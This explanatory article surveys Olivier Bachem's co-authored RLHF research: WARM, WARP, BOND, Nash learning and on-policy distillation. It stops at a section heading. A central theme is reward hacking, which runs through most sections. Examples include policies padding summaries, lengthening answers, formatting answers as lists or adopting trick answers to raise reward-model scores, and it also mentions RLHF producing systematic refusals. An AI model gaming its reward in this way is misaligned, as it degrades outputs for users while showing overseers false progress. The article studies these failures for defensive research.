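# Olivier Bachem's research on making preference-based alignment robust

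## What problem do these papers address, and what was Bachem's part in them?

Olivier Bachem is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. In 2023 and 2024, Bachem co-authored five papers on how to train language models after their initial, general training on text. Most of them are about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, fit a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The second model only approximates what people want, and long training against it tends to make the language model produce answers that the second model scores wrongly. The language model can also lose knowledge it had before. In these papers, Bachem and the co-authors look for ways to make the training less prone to both problems.

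Bachem did a PhD at ETH Zurich under Andreas Krause, with a dissertation on coresets (small summaries of large datasets with theoretical guarantees), according to Google Research's profile page *Olivier Bachem*. The page is old and still lists Bachem in the former Google Brain team. In April 2026, the entry *Olivier Bachem* in LLMpeople, a directory of AI researchers, listed Bachem as a director and research scientist at Google DeepMind, working on RLHF and other post-training. The entry cites Bachem's homepage.

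### The RLHF pipeline

Developers generally train large language models in three stages, as Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues describe in *BOND* (2024). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to follow instructions by imitating example answers, but good examples are expensive and cover only a limited range of requests. The third stage, RLHF, therefore has people pick the better of two answers, which takes less work than writing a good one.

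The first step of RLHF is to turn those choices into a reward model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, start from the SFT model and add a final layer that outputs one number, the reward $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer $y^+$ that the labeller preferred and the answer $y^-$ that the labeller rejected. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

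$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

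$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over the dataset. The loss is small when the model already ranks the preferred answer well ahead and large when it ranks the pair the wrong way round. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, compare the resulting scores with Elo ratings in chess, which likewise compress a record of pairwise results into one number per player.

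Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model, which at this stage researchers call the policy, generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this process can carry the policy a long way from the SFT model, so the standard objective includes a penalty for distance. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, write it as

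$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$ is a reference policy, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the anchor, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In practice the algorithm subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x))$ from the reward of each sampled answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer ten times as likely under the policy as under the anchor loses about 0.23 points of reward.

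*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) still follows the basic recipe. It starts from a pre-trained and fine-tuned Gemma 9B, one of Google's open-weight models, fits reward models to pairwise choices and regularises the policy towards an anchor. This anchor is a running average of the policy's past parameters. WARP and BOND also use such an average.

### Reward hacking

Suppose a company trains a model to summarise news articles. Raters compare two summaries at a time, and when they are tired or rushed they pick the longer one because it looks more thorough. The reward model then learns to give longer summaries higher scores. This mismatch between what the reward model scores highly and what readers want is called reward misspecification, and it exists before reinforcement learning begins. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes longer summaries. These may improve at first because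 they leave out less, but eventually the policy pads them, and the score keeps rising while the summaries get worse, which is called reward hacking. Meanwhile, the policy's answers look less and less like those of the SFT model, and the growing KL divergence between the two is called KL drift.

Drift and reward hacking are easy to confuse. A policy can move far from its starting point by learning something useful, and it can learn bad behavior without moving far. KL divergence is a sign of hacking only because the reward model becomes less reliable as the answers become less like those it was trained on.

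The example is invented, but its parts are well documented. Ramé and colleagues note in WARM that labellers often judge by length, bullet points or politeness when a finer judgement would take effort. In their summarisation experiments, they also tracked a control reward, a separate score that the policy was not trained to raise. It rose early in training and later fell. This makes reward hacking awkward to manage, because a developer who watches only the training reward sees steady progress and cannot tell when to stop.

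A narrow reward can have bad side effects even when it measures something desirable. In a 2023 paper, Paul Roit, Bachem and others rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with the source article. Their method made summaries considerably more faithful, and people who compared the outputs also found them more concise. But they warn in the abstract that rewarding consistency may make summaries less informative or more extractive. A summariser that copies sentences from the article will rarely contradict it.

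WARM traces hacking to two causes, the first of which is distribution shift. Developers usually collect the preference data once, from an earlier model's answers, while the policy keeps changing. The reward model must therefore score answers unlike those in its training data, and it may rely on accidental correlations and give extreme scores. A wrongly high score then moves the policy further from that data, where the reward model is even less reliable. Tests on held-out pairs from the original dataset give little protection, since accuracy on those pairs may not carry over to unfamiliar answers. Fresh labels on the policy's current answers would help, but people would have to keep annotating throughout training.

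The other cause is inconsistent labels. Labellers get tired, misunderstand instructions and have imperfect incentives, and difficult subjects require expertise that many of them lack. Ramé and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72.6% between labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the labels still contain plenty of signal, but a second labeller would have disagreed with more than a quarter of the choices. A reward model with enough capacity can memorise such choices as if they reflected real differences in quality.

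How much of that disagreement is error is debatable. WARM mostly treats it as noise around an underlying truth, though it acknowledges that people's opinions differ. Munos and colleagues give more weight to these differences. In their example, three kinds of people rank three answers differently. A policy that maximises a single score always gives the same answer, and they argue that a mixture of answers would represent the population better. A more robust reward model is the right remedy if most disagreement comes from carelessness, but estimating a single score more accurately would not solve the problem if people want different things.

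### Why the KL penalty is not enough

The penalty in the standard objective should keep the policy where the reward model is reliable and prevent forgetting, the loss of general abilities acquired in pre-training. Ramé and colleagues add a third concern in WARP, that RLHF can reduce the variety of a model's answers, in bad cases until the model systematically refuses to answer. A single number, $\beta$, sets the trade-off between addressing these three concerns and achieving the improvement that RLHF is meant to deliver.

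The policy that maximises the objective has a known form, which Sessa and colleagues give in BOND:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose a long summary and a short one are equally good and equally probable under the anchor, but the reward model wrongly scores the long one half a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy produces the long summary about 1.6 times as often as the short one. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so about 148 times as often. A half-point that the long summary deserved would have the same effect. A weak penalty therefore amplifies both the reward model's errors and its correct score differences, while a strong penalty suppresses both.

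Experiments in WARP show both sides of the dilemma. The team trained Gemma 7B with the SFT model as a fixed anchor and varied only $\beta$. Without a penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the KL divergence had reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, when the researchers stopped the run. The reward soon stalled at around −0.62 with $\beta = 0.1$ and levelled off at around −0.46 with $\beta = 0.01$. The reward scale is arbitrary, so only the comparison matters. BOND reports the same pattern across four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1, with larger penalties giving both lower reward and less drift.

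These runs give firmer evidence that a strong penalty stalls the reward than that removing the penalty leads to hacking. The stalled reward is visible in the plot. Ramé and colleagues attribute the unpenalised run's fast gains largely to hacking, but they infer this from the exploding KL divergence. They had no stronger reward model to check it with because they had trained with the largest one available. The inference is reasonable given what WARM found with a control reward.

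Reward and drift rise together, so neither is enough on its own to compare two methods. WARP and BOND plot one against the other and compare how much reward each method gets at a given KL divergence. The upper edge of such a plot is the Pareto front, the set of results that no available policy can improve on in one measure without doing worse in the other. A better method should raise the whole front, whereas changing $\beta$ mostly moves the policy along it.

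### Bachem's place among the authors

Bachem co-wrote all five papers but is first author on none of them. The following publication record comes from the page *Olivier Bachem* on dblp, a computer science bibliography.

| Paper | First posted | Venue | Bachem's place | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation (GKD) | June 2023 | ICLR 2024 | last of 7 | train a small model on its own outputs, with a larger model as teacher |
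| Nash learning | December 2023 | ICML 2024 | 15th of 18 | replace single scores with comparisons between answers |
| WARM | January 2024 | ICML 2024 | 6th of 7 | average the weights of several reward models |
| WARP | June 2024 | preprint | last of 10 | average the weights of several policies |
| BOND | July 2024 | ICLR 2025 | last of 20 | train a policy to match the best of N sampled answers |

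The last author on a machine learning paper is usually the senior researcher who supervised the project. By that convention, Bachem had a senior role in GKD, WARP and BOND, although author order doesn't show who had which idea. The evidence that Bachem had a leading role in Nash learning is weak, because that paper marks nine of its authors, not including Bachem, as equal contributors. Still, Bachem is the only person named on all five papers.

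Before this work, Bachem wrote papers on clustering, and later on learned representations and reinforcement learning in simulated environments. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2022), one of the later papers, addressed a problem closely related to distribution shift. The agent learned from a fixed dataset and received a lower reward for unfamiliar actions, so that it would choose actions the data could support.

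Bachem does not seem to have given a solo talk or interview on RLHF, or written a post about it. The only podcast episode on TWIML's *Olivier Bachem* page is about disentangled representations and a football simulator for reinforcement learning. Readers therefore have to infer Bachem's views on RLHF from papers with up to twenty authors.

### A common thesis

WARM, WARP and BOND share an argument, though none states it in quite this form. Standard RLHF depends on one reward model, one training run and one fixed anchor, and a flaw in any of them carries over into the finished policy. Developers can reduce this dependence by using more computation during training, without increasing the computation needed to run the finished model. WARM trains several reward models and combines them into one, WARP does the same with policies, and BOND trains the policy to produce in one attempt the kind of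 answer that would otherwise require selecting from N attempts.

The papers themselves support this reading. Ramé and colleagues say that WARP, a method for policy learning, "is conceived as a response to WARM", a method for reward design. Sessa and colleagues call BOND complementary to both because all three put more resources into post-training, and BOND also adopts a moving anchor like WARP's. Six people, including Bachem, worked on all three papers.

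Nash learning fits less well. WARP and BOND cite it for its use of moving averages, but Bachem is the only one of those six who worked on it. It shares the concern about exploitation, since Munos and colleagues list the potential to avoid reward hacking among the advantages of optimising preferences directly. But they locate the fault earlier in the pipeline, in the assumption that one score per answer can represent what people prefer. Averaging several models that all make this assumption would not remove the fault. GKD fits even less well because it is about how one model learns from another. Its link to the later work is mostly technical, through BOND, which cites it on how the direction of the KL divergence affects what a model learns to imitate.

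## Does averaging model weights make RLHF harder to exploit?

Averaging weights makes a learned reward harder to exploit when its flaws differ from one training run to the next, but gives little protection against flaws that every run learns. The evidence that averaging protects against reward hacking is stronger for WARM, which averages reward models, than for WARP, which averages policies, because only WARM's experiments included a separate model to check for hacking.

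### How WARM builds a reward model

If developers fine-tune the same network twice on the same preference data, they get two slightly different reward models. The two give similar scores to most familiar answers but may score unusual ones differently, and a policy trained against either model can exploit its particular mistakes. The traditional remedy, prediction ensembling, scores each answer with M models and averages the scores, so that mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. However, memory and computation grow in proportion to M, and reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the policy samples.

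WARM averages the parameters instead. Ramé and colleagues fine-tune one pre-trained model on good summaries and save copies after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. Each reward model starts from one of these copies. All of them begin with the same final scoring layer, which the team fits in advance. Every reward model then trains for 10,000 steps on the same preference pairs, but the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of units that training randomly switches off) vary between runs. The last step averages the resulting weights $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$:

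$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

The result is a single network of the original size, so scoring an answer costs no more than before.

It is surprising that this works at all. Two neural networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them unit by unit would then mix unrelated quantities. Averaging does fail for networks trained from scratch, even when they share their random starting weights. Shared pre-training avoids the problem because it puts all the copies in the same region of weight space, and fine-tuning moves each copy only a short way. Researchers call the resulting property linear mode connectivity. For two reward models and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it requires that

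$$\mathrm{Acc}\big(r_{(1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2}\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(r_{\phi_1}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(r_{\phi_2})$$

where Acc is the share of test pairs that a model ranks correctly. A blend of two models must therefore be at least as accurate as the matching blend of their accuracies.

The team checked this on 92,000 pairs of summaries written by models that had not contributed to the training data. The condition held, and blends did better than the models they came from. The gains were small, with all the accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Blending two checkpoints from a single run helped less than blending models from separate runs, because averaging is only worthwhile when the models differ enough, though they must still be close enough to average.

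### Why a weight average can differ from an ensemble

When two models are close together, the network behaves almost linearly between them, so averaging their weights gives nearly the same scores as averaging their outputs in an ensemble. With clean labels, the two methods had nearly identical accuracy. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble did. It was also slightly worse on correctly labelled training pairs but better on summaries from unfamiliar models, which suggests that it had memorised less.

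They explain the difference with a simplified model. A classifier has to predict a label $y$, either $-1$ or $+1$, from several unrelated features. Feature $j$ appears in the input as $y z_j$, where $z_j$ is a fixed vector, plus a little noise. Each training run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. Let $f_j$ be 1 if the run learns it and 0 if not. This switch appears twice in the network, since the first layer extracts the feature only if $f_j = 1$, and the final layer gives it the weight $f_j z_j$. The output of one run is therefore

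$$r(x) \approx y\sum_j f_j \cdot f_j\,|z_j|^2 = y\sum_j f_j\,|z_j|^2$$

because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. An ensemble averages this output over many runs, which turns $f_j$ into $p_j$. A weight average works on each layer separately before the layers multiply. The first layer then contributes $p_j$ and the final layer contributes another $p_j$:

$$r_{\text{ensemble}}(x) \to y\sum_j p_j\,|z_j|^2, \qquad r_{\text{weight average}}(x) \to y\sum_j p_j^2\,|z_j|^2$$

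If two features are equally strong but one is learned in 90% of runs and the other in 20%, their weights in the ensemble are 0.9 and 0.2, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. In the weight average they are 0.81 and 0.04, or about 20 to 1. This helps with random labelling errors, because different runs memorise different errors and the weight average retains few of them.

The $p^2$ factor depends only on the share of runs, $p$, that learn a feature, not on whether the feature reflects quality. A subtle sign of a good summary that only 20% of runs learn shrinks as much as noise learned equally often. A bias that every run learns has $p = 1$, so it keeps its full weight under both methods and can even gain influence relative to other features. If every run learns to favour long summaries and 80% learn to favour accurate ones, length outweighs accuracy by 1.25 to 1 in the ensemble and by 1.56 to 1 in the weight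 average. Ramé and colleagues concede that if each reward model relies mostly on summary length, WARM will probably do so too.

The derivation explains the direction of the difference better than its size. It assumes two layers, features that a run learns fully or not at all, and unlimited runs. The paper's suggested extension to $L$ layers would change the weight to $p^L$. Taken literally, this means a feature learned in 90% of runs would keep only 12% of its strength in a 20-layer network, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical accuracies on clean labels.

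### What WARM's experiments found

The experiments used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. The reward models were small versions of PaLM, an earlier Google language model, and the policies were somewhat larger versions. A much larger PaLM model supplied the preferences in place of human labellers. The control reward came from a separately pre-trained model with a larger architecture than the reward models. This model ranked 80.1% of the unfamiliar pairs correctly.

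Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on the unfamiliar pairs and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten. Every policy eventually hacked its reward, which showed up as a fall in the control reward. With six models in the average, the control reward peaked higher and fell later than with a single reward model. The policy trained on this average for 3,500 steps won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. Averaging all ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate. WARM worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model did, so the policy could move further from its starting point before it began hacking the reward. Policies trained with WARM still reached a higher control reward than those trained with a single reward model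 when 25% of the labels were wrong.

The PaLM model that supplied the preferences also judged the finished summaries, and no people judged them. The 79.4% win rate therefore shows only that the policy stayed closer to that labeller's preferences, which is a fair test of hacking in the narrow sense. But if the labeller favoured long summaries, the reward models would learn the same bias and the judge would count it as quality.

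The comparison with ensembles is also limited because, for computational reasons, the team tested ensembles of only two models. An average of two models beat an ensemble of the same two on the control reward. The six-model average had a larger advantage, but that is little evidence of how a six-model ensemble would have done.

### Comparisons with reward-model ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had already tested two cautious methods of combining an ensemble's scores: taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty when the members disagree. Both methods reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it in their tests. A weight-averaged model gives only one score, so it cannot use either method, a limitation its developers acknowledge. It also cannot use disagreement between members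 as a warning that an answer may be unlike the training data.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles generalised better when their members had separate pre-training than when they differed only in fine-tuning. WARM cannot use separately pre-trained models because it relies on linear mode connectivity, which depends on shared pre-training. Even the more diverse ensembles allowed some hacking because all their members made similar errors. In one case, policies learned to format their answers as lists.

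Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide an independent comparison in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. They trained Llama 3 8B with several defences against hacking, including a six-model WARM and five-model ensembles. GPT-4 then judged each resulting policy's answers against those of a policy trained with their own method, EPPO. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that EPPO won, so lower numbers are better for the other methods.

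| Method compared with EPPO | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76 | 78 | 68 | 66 |
| Single reward model with KL penalty | 59 | 46 | 51 | 57 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 64 | 66 | 57 | 52 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 48 | 63 | 45 | 56 |
| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 59 | 64 | 49 | 40 |
| WARM | 56 | 57 | 53 | 43 |

WARM did better than both a single unpenalised reward model and the plain ensemble on all four test sets. Against each cautious ensemble, and against a single reward model with an ordinary KL penalty, it did better on two sets and worse on two. These comparisons are indirect, since WARM was not compared directly with the other methods. They support using WARM as a less compute-intensive substitute for a plain ensemble, but they don't show that it is better than the other remedies.

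Shared errors remain a problem in newer reward models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, giving each a good answer and an altered one designed to exploit a common weakness. Each model preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of cases on average, but each had at least one weak category. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, one model chose the good answer only 21% of the time and another, from a different family, only 40%. Averaging two models that both do worse than chance on the same attack would be unlikely to fix the flaw. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories, so size alone did not help either. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested WARM directly and found that it did not remove an unwanted bias when the biased answers in the preference data were also the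 better ones.

### How WARP averages policies

WARP leaves the reward model alone and averages the policies trained on it. It has three stages.

The first stage changes the anchor in the KL penalty. Instead of keeping the SFT model as the anchor throughout, Ramé and colleagues use an exponential moving average of the policy's own weights, which they update at every step:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + \mu\,\theta_{\text{policy}}, \qquad \mu = 0.01$$

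Each update moves the anchor 1% of the way toward the policy. Once training is under way, about 63% of the anchor comes from the last 100 steps, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves more than how far it moves in total. In the experiments, the moving anchor let the reward keep rising after runs with a fixed anchor had stalled, and it gave more reward at a given KL divergence. Its weakness is that if the policy starts to exploit the reward model, the anchor gradually follows.

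In the second stage, the team trains several policies separately from the same starting point and merges them. In the main experiments there are two policies, which differ only in the order of their prompts. Let $\delta^1$ and $\delta^2$ be the changes that training made to the starting weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$, and let $\Omega$ be the angle between them. Spherical interpolation combines them as

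$$\theta_{\text{slerp}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^2$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ for an equal merge. The method applies the formula to each of the model's 28 layers separately. Measured angles were close to 90 degrees, so the two runs had changed the weights in almost unrelated directions. At 90 degrees each change gets a weight of $\sin 45^\circ \approx 0.71$. If both changes have length 1, the merged change has length $\sqrt{0.71^2 + 0.71^2} \approx 1$. A plain average gives each a weight of 0.5 and shrinks the length to $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$, which pulls the model back towards its start. The experiments matched this geometry: spherical merging raised the reward at the price of slightly more KL drift, while plain averaging mainly reduced the drift.

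The third stage deliberately moves part of the way back:

$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{slerp}}$$

The usual setting, $\eta = 0.3$, keeps 30% of the merged change. This is worthwhile if the KL divergence falls faster than the reward as $\eta$ decreases, which it did in the experiments. Under the paper's assumptions, the policy at $\eta = 0.3$ keeps at least 30% of the reward gain with at most 30% of the KL divergence. This policy then becomes the starting point for another round of all three stages.

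*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) gives independent evidence that policies trained by reinforcement learning can be blended in this way. The study trained 7B and 32B models to write programs, using rewards that were more or less strict about speed. Blends of policies from the same SFT model worked, but on hard problems they only moved along an existing trade-off. Fewer programs failed for being too slow, but more gave wrong answers, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. This does not contradict WARP's better front, because WARP merges policies trained on the same reward and these policies were trained on different ones. It does suggest that blending does not automatically bring improvement.

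### What WARP achieved on Gemma 7B

Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds on Gemma 7B and compared the results with two versions of Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. A judgement of "slightly better" scored 0.5 points, "better" 1 and "much better" 1.5, with negative points for a loss. The table shows average scores.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
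|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The most informative comparison is between WARP and the single run, because both used the same reward model and training method. Merging raised the score against Mixtral from 0.07 to 0.13 in one round and to 0.18 after three, with no gain after that. Even 0.18 is well below an average verdict of "slightly better". The gain also took more training. Three rounds with two policies each add up to 46,000 steps, while a standard run in the paper has 9,000, and the paper doesn't include a single run with as many steps as the three rounds combined.

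After the third round, WARP outscored Gemma 1.1 on all six benchmarks. It scored 66.8 against 55.6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and its lead on the other five ranged from 1.2 points on general knowledge to 6.4 on a programming test. These gaps can't show how much merging contributed, because Gemma 1.1 had a different training recipe and the paper gives no benchmark scores for the SFT model or for a single run. The scores do make it unlikely that WARP badly damaged these abilities.

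It is less clear whether WARP reduces reward hacking. The team had no control reward, so they could not check for it directly, and they say their reward model reflects human preferences accurately only near the SFT model. A higher reward at the same KL divergence could come from better answers or from more efficient exploitation of the reward model. Because all the policies train on the same reward model, they may learn to exploit the same flaw, and merging would then preserve that behavior.

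Answer length suggests that the policies exploited the reward model to some extent. Answers grew longer as policies moved away from the SFT model, and the third round's answers were longer than the first's at the same KL divergence. Bachem and his coauthors treat this as a form of reward hacking. To counter it, they subtracted 0.0005 times an answer's length from the reward in one training run, which made the answers much shorter. Merging that policy with one trained without the penalty reduced the length bias and also improved the trade-off between reward and drift from the SFT model.

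## What changes when a model is trained on comparisons instead of raw scores?

Training on comparisons removes one source of reward hacking, the reward model's exaggerated scores, but a policy can still learn to give answers that win comparisons they should lose. BOND uses the reward model only to rank answers and ignores how far apart their scores are. Nash learning replaces scores with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first.

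### Distillation from a teacher

BOND draws on *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), which introduced generalized knowledge distillation (GKD). In ordinary distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a fixed set of texts. When it later writes on its own, an early mistake can take it into situations those texts never covered. A GKD student writes its own answers during training, and at each token it adjusts its probabilities for every possible next token towards those of a larger teacher model. On a news summarisation task, a student trained with GKD on 5% of the articles, without reference summaries, outperformed one trained with ordinary distillation on the full dataset. Researchers are still studying when the method fails, for instance in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026).

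The student's behavior depends on the direction of the KL divergence it is trained to minimize. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$, is large when the student rarely produces answers the teacher often gives. Minimizing it makes the student cover everything the teacher does, and a small student may then also produce poor answers that the teacher would avoid. Backward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$, is large when the student produces answers the teacher rarely would, so minimizing it makes the student's answers safer but less varied.

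### How BOND imitates best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling improves answers without training, but each answer takes N times as much compute to produce. Sessa and colleagues train the policy to match the output distribution of best-of-N while drawing only one sample per answer.

They first work out what that distribution is. Let $p(y)$ be the quantile of answer $y$, meaning the share of the anchor's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. Best-of-N sampling keeps $y$ only if the other $N-1$ answers all score lower, which happens with probability $p(y)^{N-1}$, and any of the N draws could be $y$. If ties are rare enough to ignore, then

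$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y\mid x) = N\,p(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)$$

With $N=4$, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes $4 \times 0.9^3 \approx 2.9$ times as likely as before, and a median answer becomes half as likely ($4 \times 0.5^3 = 0.5$).

The same distribution solves an ordinary RLHF problem. Putting $r = \log p$ and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$ into the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives

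$$\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)\exp\big((N-1)\log p(y)\big) = \pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)\,p(y)^{N-1}$$

which is the best-of-N distribution up to a constant. Choosing N therefore amounts to choosing the strength of the penalty, with a larger N allowing more drift. The logarithm also makes bad answers matter most. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises the reward by 3.9, while moving from the median to the top raises it by only 0.7.

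Sessa and colleagues train the policy by minimising the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of the forward and backward KL divergences. The forward part is supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N samples. The backward part is reinforcement learning with $\log p$ as the reward. They estimate $p$ by drawing several answers from the anchor and counting how many score no higher than the policy's answer. In a summarisation test with $N=8$, an equal mix brought the policy close to the target on both forward and backward KL. Forward KL alone raised the quantiles of the policy's answers much less.

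With a large N, this procedure takes a lot of compute and amplifies errors in the estimate of $p$. The solution is to repeat a step with a small N. Taking the better of two answers from a policy that already matches best-of-2 gives best-of-4, another round gives best-of-8, and so on.

### J-BOND and the Gemma experiments

The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three answers per prompt, one from the policy and two from the anchor. It fine-tunes the policy on the better of the two anchor answers. The policy's own answer receives a reward of $-\log 16 \approx -2.77$ if it scores below both anchor answers, and zero otherwise.

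The number 16 makes the crude reward equal $\log p$ on average for a median answer. Such an answer loses to both anchor answers with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so its expected reward is $-0.25 \times \log 16 = -\log 2 = \log 0.5$. The match is close at the 10th percentile (−2.25 against −2.30) but poor at the 1st (−2.72 against −4.61), so J-BOND penalizes the worst answers less than exact best-of-N distillation would. J-BOND's anchor is a moving average of the policy's weights, as in WARP, and an optional extra KL penalty slows the policy's drift from the anchor.

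On Gemma 7B, Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at four KL strengths. J-BOND's reward kept rising while its KL divergence from the SFT model grew steadily, and it achieved more reward at a given divergence than any of the four REINFORCE runs. However, REINFORCE had a fixed anchor, unlike J-BOND. In WARP's experiments, a moving anchor improved this trade-off by itself, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from imitating best-of-N. Google also used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models, including the 7B model that WARP later outscored.

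### Do ranks prevent reward hacking?

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that BOND resists reward hacking better than standard RLHF because its reward depends only on rank and mainly discourages bad answers. Their experiments don't test this, because the plots show only the reward the policy trained on, with no separate control reward.

The conjecture is plausible for errors in the scale of the scores. In standard RLHF with a weak KL penalty, an undeserved lead in score can make an answer many times more likely. Best-of-4 limits that increase to a factor of four relative to the anchor, however extreme the score.

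Training on comparisons does not correct errors in how the reward model ranks answers, and repeated rounds compound those errors. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that the reward model ranks above every honest answer. Best-of-4 sampling returns a trick answer about 0.4% of the time. Ten exact rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1024, which returns one 64% of the time. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N leads to overoptimisation. With their iterative method, developers don't have to choose N in advance, but they still have to decide when to stop.

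### When one score per answer is not enough

BOND's rankings still come from a reward model that gives each answer one score. Munos and colleagues show that such scores can fail to represent a group's preferences even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst. One ranks them C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on each pair.

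A policy that always gives A loses two thirds of its comparisons with a policy that always gives C, and the other two answers have the same problem. Giving each answer a third of the time avoids it. Against this mixture, A ties with itself, beats B two thirds of the time and beats C one third of the time, for an average of exactly one half. B and C do no better. The mixture is the Nash equilibrium, which Munos and colleagues define as

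$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \; \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that an answer from $\pi$ wins against one from $\pi'$.

The equilibrium is also more stable. In a similar example with three groups of people, raising one group's share from just below a third to just above it makes an unpenalised score-maximising policy switch completely from one answer to another, but barely changes the equilibrium probabilities.

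How much this matters in practice depends on how common such cycles are. Munos and colleagues construct theirs by hand and don't measure how often cycles occur in real preference data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also criticizes the assumption of consistent rankings, calling it a decisive disadvantage of most theoretical work.

Their other argument for preference models applies even when preferences aren't cyclic. Whenever the Bradley-Terry model fits imperfectly, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the labellers compared, so a reward model can go out of date as the policy changes. An ideal preference model gives the right probability for each pair, whatever the other answers are, though a model trained on limited data can still be wrong about unfamiliar pairs. In their summarisation data, a preference model with 3 billion parameters agreed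 with human ratings about 78% of the time, against 76% for a reward model of the same size.

### How Nash-MD looks for the equilibrium

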